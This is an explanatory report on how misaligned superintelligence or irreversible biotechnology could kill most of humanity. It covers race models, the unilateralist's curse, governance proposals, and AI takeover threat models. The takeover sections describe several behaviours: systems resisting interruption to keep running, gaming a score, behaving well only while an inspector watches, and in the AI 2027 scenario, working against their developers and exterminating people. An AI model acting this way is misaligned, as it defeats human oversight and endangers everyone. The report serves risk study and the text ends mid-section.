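# Technological Dystopia: How Misaligned Superintelligence or Irreversible Biotechnology Could Destroy Most of Humanity

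## What these scenarios describe

In this report, a technological dystopia is a future in which a technology has killed most people and the survivors cannot restore what was lost, or can do so only with great difficulty. These scenarios start from an unusually favourable position, in which people broadly agree that they want peace and less disease and poverty, and no large faction wants the others dead. Most people die anyway, killed either by an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than its makers and pursues goals they did not intend, or by a change to living things that spreads and that nobody can reverse. A small group may survive because its members have money, high position or early access to protection such as a vaccine or a sealed shelter.

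"Technological dystopia" has no standard definition, and "dystopia" alone is used in many ways. Siméon (2021), in *Utopia, Dystopia*, an interview with the historian Gregory Claeys, treats utopia and dystopia as literary concepts: visions of a future "gone good or wrong" used to criticise the present. The questionnaire behind *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) uses "dystopia" more narrowly, to mean that advanced AI overtakes the world's governments and imposes a rule most of humanity finds unacceptable, such as one with constant surveillance or extreme poverty. People in that future are oppressed but alive. The questionnaire covers mass death under a separate item, "civilizational collapse", and gives the example of a famine after people lose control of an automated food supply. This report uses "technological dystopia" in a sense closer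 to the survey's collapse than to its dystopia, so estimates for one cannot be used for the other.

"Shared values" here means broad agreement on which outcomes are good. Even with such agreement, two governments that both want a world without epidemics may disagree about whether a given laboratory is safe, distrust each other's claims about what happens inside it, or find that neither of them controls it.

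### The two dangers and the protected few

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field that matters for power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended. For example, a system that learns to maximise a score may raise it in a way its makers would have forbidden had they thought of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question, because badly specified objectives and unexpected behaviour in new situations can do great damage without any hostile intention.

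Writers on the subject disagree about how much follows from misalignment alone. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of competing visions of AI's future, quotes an advocacy text whose writers expect a misaligned superintelligence to "take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity", directly or as a side effect of other operations. Sienicki and Sienicki make the weaker claim that a capable system may come to seek resources, continued operation and freedom of action because these can help it achieve many different goals. Whether a particular system does so depends on its design and the limits around it. This weaker claim is enough for a scenario, but a prediction would need the stronger claim or a good estimate of how often systems would seek these things. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes, could in principle happen without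 mass killing.

An irreversible biological change is a change in living things that spreads or passes to offspring and that people have no available means of undoing. Such a change need not be catastrophic. Australians live with the rabbits that settlers released, even though nobody can remove them all. The scenarios require a change that is also deadly on a global scale. One candidate is mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life.

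Concern about biology does not depend on concern about AI. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that engineered plagues could end civilization before a superintelligence could. Biotechnology has enormous public support and, unlike nuclear weapons, needs no heavy industry, so many individuals may soon be able to misuse it, especially as software makes it easier. But this argument covers plagues in general, and a plague that burns out or is stopped by a vaccine is not an irreversible change in the sense above, however many people it kills.

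Protective technology is anything that lowers a person's chance of dying in the catastrophe, such as vaccines, filtered air, shelters or defensive AI. An insulated elite is a small group whose money, position or access gives it a much better chance of survival than others. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a futures study, includes private bunkers, underground and on the moon, for an "ultra-elite", while the masses hope that technology will keep things stable. Unlike a private bunker, a refuge is a stocked, isolated place meant to help a group outlast the catastrophe and then rebuild. Protection may also affect behavior before a catastrophe through moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss.

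### Four outcomes

A global catastrophe kills or gravely harms a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Public debate often treats the two as the same. Sienicki and Sienicki separate them by asking whether, in a given future, humans are alive, have enough civilizational capacity, and have a meaningful say in where civilization goes. The permanent loss of any one of these is an existential endpoint. These three endpoints and a catastrophe from which humanity recovers are the four possible outcomes.

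| Outcome | Who is alive | What is gone for good |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable global catastrophe | Survivors, possibly few | The dead, but neither the capacity to rebuild nor control of the future |
| Irreversible civilizational collapse | Survivors, possibly many | The capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization |
| Permanent disempowerment | Possibly billions, and possibly prosperous | Meaningful influence over the long-term future, and any realistic way to regain it |
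| Human extinction | Nobody | The species |

Recovery means building a civilization that gives people a viable future, even if its institutions and machines differ from today's. A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable. Extinction means that no living human remains, so a population too small or too unhealthy to reproduce is not yet extinct. The endpoints can overlap, since survivors of a collapse may also be disempowered.

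The death of most people is compatible with every row of the table and is not itself an endpoint. A catastrophe that kills billions falls short of extinction if anyone survives, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that two disasters with similar losses can lead to very different futures, depending on whether knowledge, coordination and the means of reconstruction survive. A technological dystopia includes irreversible collapses that follow mass death and recoverable catastrophes from which recovery is slow and difficult. It excludes disempowerment without mass death and, strictly speaking, extinction, which leaves no survivors to restore anything.

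Even with the same death toll, the two dangers would leave survivors in different situations. After a biological catastrophe, they would face an altered environment, but no rival intelligence would control it. If a misaligned superintelligence has killed most people and is still running, the survivors may also have lost control of their future, and rebuilding would then depend on a system that has already acted against them.

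Probability notation keeps the killing and the permanence apart. For a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about, Sienicki and Sienicki write, in effect:

P(catastrophe and existential endpoint) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has happened. They put no numbers into the formula, but invented ones show how it works. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent and Q is 80 percent, the chance of an existential outcome by this route is 1 percent. Better prevention lowers the chance of catastrophe, and better preparation for survival and recovery raises Q. The total risk also includes existential outcomes that happen without such a catastrophe, for instance if people slowly hand over decisions to machines until they can no longer reverse the process.

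"Cannot restore" is the hardest part of the definition to establish. If the survivors have failed to rebuild after a hundred years, the collapse has been long, but they might still rebuild in the next hundred. Calling a collapse irreversible requires explaining why the surviving societies could never reorganise, and evidence of enormous damage does not explain that.

### The scale of the loss

About 8 billion people are alive, so a catastrophe that killed most of them would kill more than 4 billion. A death toll just over that threshold would leave roughly as many people as lived in the mid-1970s. If 99 percent die, 80 million remain, somewhat fewer than live in Germany. If 99.99 percent die, 800,000 remain, about the population of San Francisco, though they might be scattered over several continents. The worst pandemics on record killed a far smaller share of the world's population. The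 Black Death may have killed a tenth, and the influenza of 1918 an estimated 3 to 6 percent.

When mortality is this high, the death toll is a poor guide to how many people are left. Raising mortality from 99 to 99.99 percent increases deaths by only 1 percent but reduces the number of survivors by 99 percent.

By the same arithmetic, a protected group would make up a large share of the people left to rebuild only if nearly everyone else died. Suppose that 100,000 people have shelters that work perfectly. They would be one in 800 survivors at 99 percent mortality and one in eight at 99.99 percent.

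### Scenario and forecast

These scenarios don't show how likely such a future is. A scenario describes what would follow from a set of conditions, whereas a forecast gives the probability of an event, usually by some date. Climate researchers have often had to explain this difference. In the preface to a workshop report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2023), the working-group co-chairs describe scenarios as plausible descriptions of the future that rest on consistent assumptions about its driving forces, and as "neither predictions nor forecasts". CONSTRAIN's *How not to interpret the emissions scenarios in the IPCC report* compares them to "what-if?" thought experiments and adds that no amount of analysis or selection gives them predictive power.

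A scenario can therefore be well reasoned and very improbable. Each added condition (agreement on values, a technology that fails, deaths in the billions, a protected few) can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true, even though detail tends to make a story feel more believable. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that many proposed AI catastrophes depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise, and that evidence for one step in a chain does not support the whole chain.

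Foresight studies do not always keep to the distinction. Between 2022 and 2024 a French working group traced possible paths for humanity to the end of the century, and Fondation 2100's *21st Century Visions* summarises the result in English. The group drew the future as a tree that branches in 2025, 2040 and 2060. In the version that Aubert (2025) presented in *Visions 2100*, a thick branch earns three points and a thin one earns one. A world of over-armed blocs ends up with 7 points, while a "techno-humanist" world and a partial collapse get 5 each. Aubert (2024), in *Visions du 21ème siècle*, explains that the scores are rough estimates of how probable the end states are. The report admits that the scoring is somewhat arbitrary but defends it as useful for teaching. The points are best read as the group's judgement about where present behaviour leads. The study's conclusion, which Fondation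 2100 (2025) published separately, emphasises that different choices now lead to very different societies in 2100.

The techno-humanist path is the study's closest match to the united world from which technological dystopias start. Technology serves society, and according to the summary, the path "assumes that the world enjoys lasting peace" and that populations take an active, democratic part in choosing technologies. In Aubert's account, governments and firms trust technical fixes until about 2040, without much changing how people live. Around the middle of the century, the large technology companies accept a moratorium on human-level artificial intelligence, brain implants, lethal autonomous weapons and some alterations of the human genome. The moratorium is modelled on the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed to limit their own work on recombinant DNA. By 2100 energy is cheap,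 and the great powers depend on one another too much for a major war. But a large part of humanity lives at the margins, and access to some technologies is still very unequal.

The study counts technology, with climate and war, among three existential threats to humanity. In one of its additional scenarios, "techno-enslavement", governments use technology to subjugate populations that have accepted or submitted to a protective order, though the group thought this was very unlikely to cover the whole planet. The extreme cases, which the English summary calls "dystopian", result from a nuclear war, a giant solar storm that destroys electrical and digital networks, a massive volcanic eruption, and a steep rise in sea level as Antarctic ice melts. Technology plays a part in the first two, but none of the four begins with a machine or an organism escaping the control of well-meaning people.

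The scenarios of technological dystopia keep the lasting peace and common purpose of the techno-humanist world but drop the assumption that its technology stays under control. The moratorium may come too late, one laboratory may break it, or an organism may already have spread before anyone thinks of a ban. The unequal access to technology that the French group left in place then helps determine who survives.

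## Why agreement on values does not remove the danger

People who agree on what a good future is may still build machines that don't pursue it, race one another to build the machines first, or misjudge an experiment. A few people may also reject the consensus. Agreement helps far more against some of these failures than against others.

### Putting a shared goal into a machine

Even if every government and laboratory wanted an AI system to cure diseases without harming anyone, developers would still have to turn that wish into something a machine can learn from. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward a system for results that look like what they want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. The system may raise its score in unwanted ways. Many different goals would also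 produce the same good behaviour in training, so trainers cannot tell from that behaviour which goal the system has.

Neither failure comes from disagreement about values, so agreement would not prevent them. In November 2026 the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for making a model behave reliably as its developers want (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). The institute also sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). These gaps don't show that such systems will be dangerous, and Rendall and colleagues call the likelihood of a misaligned superintelligence controversial. Agreement could help indirectly by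 giving safety researchers more time.

### Racing without hostility

Researchers get less time if their employers are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple mathematical model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

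Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. All the teams fear the disaster equally.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any capability, including its own, so that all of them choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e to that team, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

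s = µ/(en)

if µ is smaller than en. If µ is larger, the teams take full precautions. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With µ = 1, two teams at full enmity face a 50 percent risk of disaster, and halving their enmity reduces the risk to zero. With more teams, lower enmity can still be dangerous. Five teams at half enmity face a 60 percent risk, and twenty teams face a 50 percent risk at an enmity of only 0.1.

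Knowledge makes matters worse. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams and µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% | 39% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 10% |

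The main result is that the danger grows with enmity, information and, in most situations, the number of teams. It shrinks as µ grows, because skimping on safety then gives a team less of an advantage. The 39 percent in the table is striking because the two teams barely mind losing to each other. They still cut corners because if only one team took every precaution, it would lose to a weaker, less careful one.

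Governments with the same goals could still have some enmity in this sense. Each might prefer to win because it suspects that the other would be careless or would abuse the power that a superintelligence brings. They might also disagree about how large the risk is, which the model leaves out by assuming that everyone knows the odds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. In their model, the firms race forever if the risk is low and do not race if it is high. If governments act on how large they believe the risk to be, one that wrongly thinks it is small will race, even if it wants the same future as its cautious rival.

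Correct beliefs may not stop the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which competition pushes firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off.

These results are about idealised players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race on 338 people matched in pairs. In each round, a participant chose between Safe development, worth one step of progress, and Unsafe development, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers expected people to play safer when the maximum was higher, and personal attitudes to risk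 to predict their choices. The data supported neither expectation, and Unsafe play was about as common at 90 percent as at 60.

Participants chose Unsafe more often after a rival had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they need to be tested again. Also, a setback in the experiment affected only the participant who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would affect everyone.

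Fear of falling behind can start a race that neither side wanted. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. Rendall and colleagues see one forming around AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to reach human-level AI. Yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

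### The unilateralist's curse

Groups that gain nothing from being first can still cause a disaster through honest misjudgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers an initiative that any one of several groups can carry out alone. Every group acts for the common good, but each relies on its own estimate of whether the initiative would do more good than harm. The most optimistic group's estimate therefore determines whether the initiative goes ahead, and the more groups there are, the more likely that estimate is to be badly wrong.

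Suppose that a project is in fact harmful and that each of n groups independently misjudges it as safe with probability p. One group holds back with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that someone goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each group independently judges correctly 95 percent of the time, the chance that at least one misjudges is 40 percent for 10 groups and 64 percent for 20.

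In Bostrom and colleagues' version, each group's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single group wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time, and with four groups the chance that at least one does so is about one half. One of their historical cases is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them, and in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so, reportedly because he thought a few "could do little harm". A current example is the gene drive, a technique that passes an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring, so that it can spread through a wild population. Scientists disagree about its uses and risks, and a single release could decide the matter for everyone.

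The 40 and 64 percent figures assume that the groups' errors are independent. If all ten groups trust the same flawed study, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone goes ahead falls back towards 5 percent. Groups that talk to one another can pool their evidence or take a vote. A group that cannot communicate can still allow for the curse by asking whether the project would look good even if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one of the paper's examples, where the project's value and the groups' errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two such groups should act only if it estimates the value at above 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1.

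The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw that afflicts all agents, including rational ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally. This defense has some merit. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. They answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. The objection is weak for the release of a lethal organism, because society may not get the chance to learn from that mistake as it can from a bad leak.

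National law solves only part of the problem. If each country decides for itself whether to allow a project, whether it goes ahead depends on the most permissive country instead of the most optimistic laboratory.

### When a few dissenters are enough

Even if most people agree on values, some technologies might allow the few who don't to cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but enough people would do it to make cities uninhabitable.

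Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global problems of cooperation, and human motives vary as widely as they do now. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, even though over 99.99 percent of humanity would not be among them.

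Persuading more people to share the majority's values would do little to reduce the danger from a weapon of this kind. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to use it might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance how destructive such a technology would be, so nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take thousands of willing users or just one. Reducing the number of potential attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed to cause it lies between the two.

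Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question. He counts the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, as devastation, which is a lower threshold than the death of most of humanity. In a reply called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has not yet seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or hacking.

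The absence of a trend towards danger is good evidence against a steady drift, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, inexpensive instructions that would let an ordinary small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows such a recipe today. Nielsen expects people to find one eventually, because the atomic bomb also looked impossible to anyone who did not know the physics, though he offers this as an opinion, not a proof. A superintelligence could speed up the search, and it would not have to be misaligned to do so. Nielsen points out that even a perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm if it served a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sought weapons to kill nearly all humans.

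### Accidents

Accidents can happen even when everyone agrees and no one is competing. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. They had assumed that only one of the two main forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed even more, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

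Twelve years earlier, physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. Bostrom calls it lucky that the later calculation was the wrong one. He reserves a separate category for technologies with a hidden risk that would lead even well-coordinated people to go ahead, in the belief that the benefits outweigh the costs, and to devastate civilization by mistake. (Knowingly accepting a risk is a different kind of failure.)

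Shared values do not correct a wrong calculation. When laboratories all make the same mistake, their agreement will even look like confirmation. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning human-level AI could make governments and companies complacent. More checking before an irreversible step would help, and a world without rivalry could take the time to do it.

### Agreement that might not survive more power

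People may also agree only because none of them can get everything they want. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* says that people who broadly agree on good outcomes in today's world may want very different things if they become much more powerful. It adds that AI may give some of them that power, and that the future they then create may be a catastrophe by most other people's standards.

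A utilitarian and a Christian, for example, can work together against poverty. With far more control over the world, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient systems for producing pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a terrible loss. AI Impacts quotes Katja Grace's simpler case of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two are in conflict if there isn't enough energy to finish both projects.

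The argument applies most strongly to people who want to maximize a single value. Many utilitarians and Christians also care about consent, or would accept a world in which others live differently, and an AI that served them would have no reason to override those preferences. AI Impacts also counters that all humans might substantially agree on good outcomes if they reflected for long enough. Even a future that most people would hate would cause mass death only if the newly powerful group wanted to get rid of people or took what they need to live.

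Even so, the possibility matters before anyone has such power. If two allies suspect that their values would diverge, each has a reason to mind the other's victory, which is what enmity means in the race model.

### What agreement does prevent

Shared values still greatly reduce some of the dangers. Wars over conflicting goals and deliberate mass killing by governments become much less likely when no government wants them. Bostrom expects better values to help little if anyone can cause mass destruction, but much more if only a few powerful states can. A technology that gave an advantage to whichever state struck first would be far less alarming if the rivals were as friendly as Finland and Sweden. Values can also matter in the first years of a dangerous biotechnology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it and their employers can screen them.

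Agreement also weakens races. In every row of the table above, lower enmity reduces the danger or removes it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, partly because teams that cooperate could then agree to stop racing altogether. Countries may not need shared values to do this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model in which governments either pause completely or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and concludes that self-interest could drive countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

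The Asilomar agreement on recombinant DNA is a precedent for restraint among people with a common purpose. A large group of American microbiologists stopped the research in mid-1974, and their moratorium held until February 1975, when the conference agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. This is encouraging, but the pause lasted well under a year and the researchers expected to return to their experiments.

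Broad agreement can therefore prevent catastrophes that depend on hostility between governments. It also reduces the pressure to race and the risk from the unilateralist's curse, provided that people trust and talk to one another. Misalignment and accidents remain almost as likely, except where agreement gives people more time to prevent them, and a weapon that a few people could use on their own remains just as dangerous. Agreement might not last once some people had far more power than others.

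### From a principle to an agreement that works

A British proposal shows how much work remains after governments accept a principle. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November, he named the plan the "Manchester Compact". Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

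The announcement lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham wants major safeguards before the Manchester summit in November 2027, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

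Few governments would object to any of this in principle. But the first guardrail requires something that nobody knows how to guarantee, according to the institute's own letter, written the day before the announcement. The third provides for checks on developers, but the announcement does not explain how one state could verify what another is doing, or what would happen to a state that broke the agreement.

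Agreements on AI would be hard to verify. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is not easy to count, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise, though they add that advanced AI might itself help to monitor agreements. Information from inspections could support a working agreement but speed up a race if the agreement fails. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to sustain a slower pace. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where rivals have no agreement to protect, they usually take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that verification slows the race during development but makes its final "breakout" stage less stable.

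Enforcement is also difficult if the compact needs every leading AI state to take part. A single government could then block it by refusing, even if that government wanted a safe future and only thought the terms were mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because the government with the lowest opinion of the agreement decides for all the others.

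## How a misaligned superintelligence could kill most people

To kill most people, a misaligned superintelligence would need enough power to act on its goals, and killing people would have to serve those goals better than leaving them alone. Researchers disagree most about the second condition, and some who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously still expect a large part of humanity to survive one.

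### How training can produce the wrong goal

A system may raise its score in ways its makers did not want, but an imperfect score is not always dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki show why with a simple formula. Let G_H(π) be how good people would judge a course of action π to be, and G_S(π) the score it earns. If

G_S(π) = a × G_H(π) + b, with a greater than 0,

the score ranks every course of action just as people would, and the same one comes out on top. Fahrenheit and Celsius are related in this way, and they always agree about which day was hottest. The danger arises when the course of action with the highest score is one that people would reject.

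Suppose a hospital rewards a scheduling system for shortening its waiting list. The system can shorten the list by getting patients treated faster or by removing them untreated. If removing them is easier, the system scores best by doing that, even though the hospital wanted them treated.

Even a better score would not show which goal the system had learned. For example, a system that had learned to satisfy an inspector might behave as intended until the inspector left.

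### Why many goals favour power

An action has instrumental value if it helps to achieve some other goal. Continued operation often has such value. Sienicki and Sienicki write V(π) for the value that a system can expect from a plan π, judged by the system's own standard. A system that chooses plans by this standard will favour staying on if

V(continue) > V(stop).

Suppose a system's only goal is to find a cure for a disease, and it has a 90 percent chance of success if it keeps running but a 40 percent chance if people interrupt it. It would then have a reason to keep running, even if it had no fear of death. It would lose that reason if another system could be relied on to finish the work equally well. If its goals also gave enough weight to obeying an authorised shutdown, it would prefer to shut down.

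A similar argument applies to money, computing power and energy. If a system gains new options without giving anything up, its best available plan cannot get worse and may get better. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke resistance, so it is not always worthwhile. Sienicki and Sienicki also discuss a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that the best plans in certain idealised decision problems tend to keep options open. The proof covers only the best possible plans, and a trained system may follow quite different ones.

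These arguments apply most strongly to a system that pursues long-term goals, plans well and gives no weight to human authority, but they don't show that training will produce such a system.

### From a failure to a catastrophe

Several steps separate a badly behaved system from the death of most people, and something could stop the process at each one. The table lists the steps that Sienicki and Sienicki propose, with examples of what might stop each.

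| Step | What has to happen | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous behaviour | A system acts against its makers' intentions, or people misuse it | Better training, and tests that lead developers to withhold it |
| Real effects | Its actions or advice change something in the outside world | Narrow permissions, and approval before irreversible actions |
| Spread | Damage passes to other systems, sectors or countries | Alternative suppliers, separate networks, manual procedures |
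| Failed intervention | People cannot stop the process in time | Monitoring, clear authority and working substitutes |
| Catastrophe | The harm reaches the scale of a whole civilization | Emergency services and local supplies |
| Failed recovery | Survivors cannot rebuild | Surviving people, knowledge, tools and institutions |

The steps can overlap, and some disasters would skip one or more of them.

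Sienicki and Sienicki also describe six conditions that make a system acting on its own more dangerous. The first is capability at the tasks that matter, which a high exam score does not guarantee. The second is autonomy, which lets the system take many steps without asking permission. The third is access, which lets it affect the world through software, machines or people who follow its advice. The fourth is persistence, which lets the effects of its activity build up over time. The fifth is strategic competence, the ability to anticipate opponents and adjust to what they do. The sixth is weak safeguards around the system.

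A disaster need not meet all six conditions. One bad action in a critical place could have lasting effects even if the system then stopped. But a takeover against human opposition would need nearly all of them, which gives people several ways to intervene. For example, a brilliant system that can only answer questions for a few supervised scientists is less dangerous than the same system in charge of a power grid.

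Damage can spread because essential services depend on one another. Electricity supports communications, communications support logistics, and logistics bring food and medicine. A failure may also hinder its own repair, as when a loss of communications makes repair crews harder to direct. Such a cascade could kill a great many people even if no system aimed to kill them. It less convincingly explains the death of most of humanity, since people live far apart and some depend much less on modern infrastructure than others. That outcome more plausibly requires a system that continues to work against the survivors.

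Switching the system off is a good defence when people notice the danger in time, know which machines to stop and can reach them. It is a weaker defence if copies run in several countries, or if banks and hospitals depend on the system and have no substitute. An organisation might keep the legal right to shut down a system it can no longer do without. Shutdown also cannot undo harm already done.

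Having many safeguards helps only if they do not all fail together. Suppose five safeguards each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail at once in 1 case out of 100,000. If there is also a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw that defeats all five, such as reliance on the same faulty AI model, the risk rises to about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. A superintelligence working against its overseers would be a shared cause of failure, because it could look for weaknesses in every safeguard.

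### A sudden takeover

The best-known recent story of a takeover is the "race" ending of AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025. An American company finds signs that its most advanced system is working against it, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The system designs a successor to serve its own goals, and the successor is so useful that officials give it more and more authority over the economy and the armed forces. American and Chinese systems eventually negotiate a settlement that humans take for a peace agreement.

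*My response to AI 2027* (2025) quotes a passage in which the resulting AI expands around people for about three months, covering land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it "finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment" and kills them with biological weapons.

The takeover is sudden only at the end. Over years, people give the system the access and autonomy it lacked at first, mostly because doing so makes them richer or safer from rivals. The system kills people only after robots can do everything it once relied on people for, because an earlier open attack would have endangered its own power supply and factories.

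*My response to AI 2027* objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary technology without considering that the same technology could make people much better at detecting and surviving an attack. This is a strong objection to any scenario in which some advanced AI remains loyal to people. It is weaker against AI 2027 itself, because every leading system there has joined the settlement by 2030, leaving people with no independent defence. A central question is therefore whether the systems would all end up on one side.

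### A slow loss of influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route that requires no attack and no sudden jump in AI's abilities. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national output as pay, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 percent of output. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep relying on humans will fall behind those that don't.

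States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. A government that lived on the profits of AI and used machines for policing could have even less reason to listen, and its citizens could no longer threaten it effectively with strikes or revolt.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer obtain basic necessities. People could starve even in a booming economy, because growth does not create more land. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share of spending falls to 2 percent. People would have twice as much to spend, but if all land went to the highest bidder, they might be able to afford only about 2 percent of it. Farming now uses more than a third. Better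 farming methods would reduce the amount they needed, though perhaps not by enough.

The slow route leads to mass death only if three further conditions hold. People would have to lose most of their income from work, with neither property nor public payments able to replace it. AI-run businesses would have to compete for the land, energy and materials that keep people alive, or stop maintaining the supply chains that feed them. People would also have to lose the political power to reverse these changes. If governments keep redistributing wealth, people could instead live comfortably but remain permanently dependent.

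In this account, no AI system has to disobey its owner. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI with its developers' intentions would not be enough, because the drift comes from competition between the organisations that use them. The two routes can also combine, since a society that has already handed its farms, factories and army to AI systems has given a misaligned one most of the access it would need.

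### Would a takeover kill everyone?

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues in his post *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would have two reasons to kill them all.

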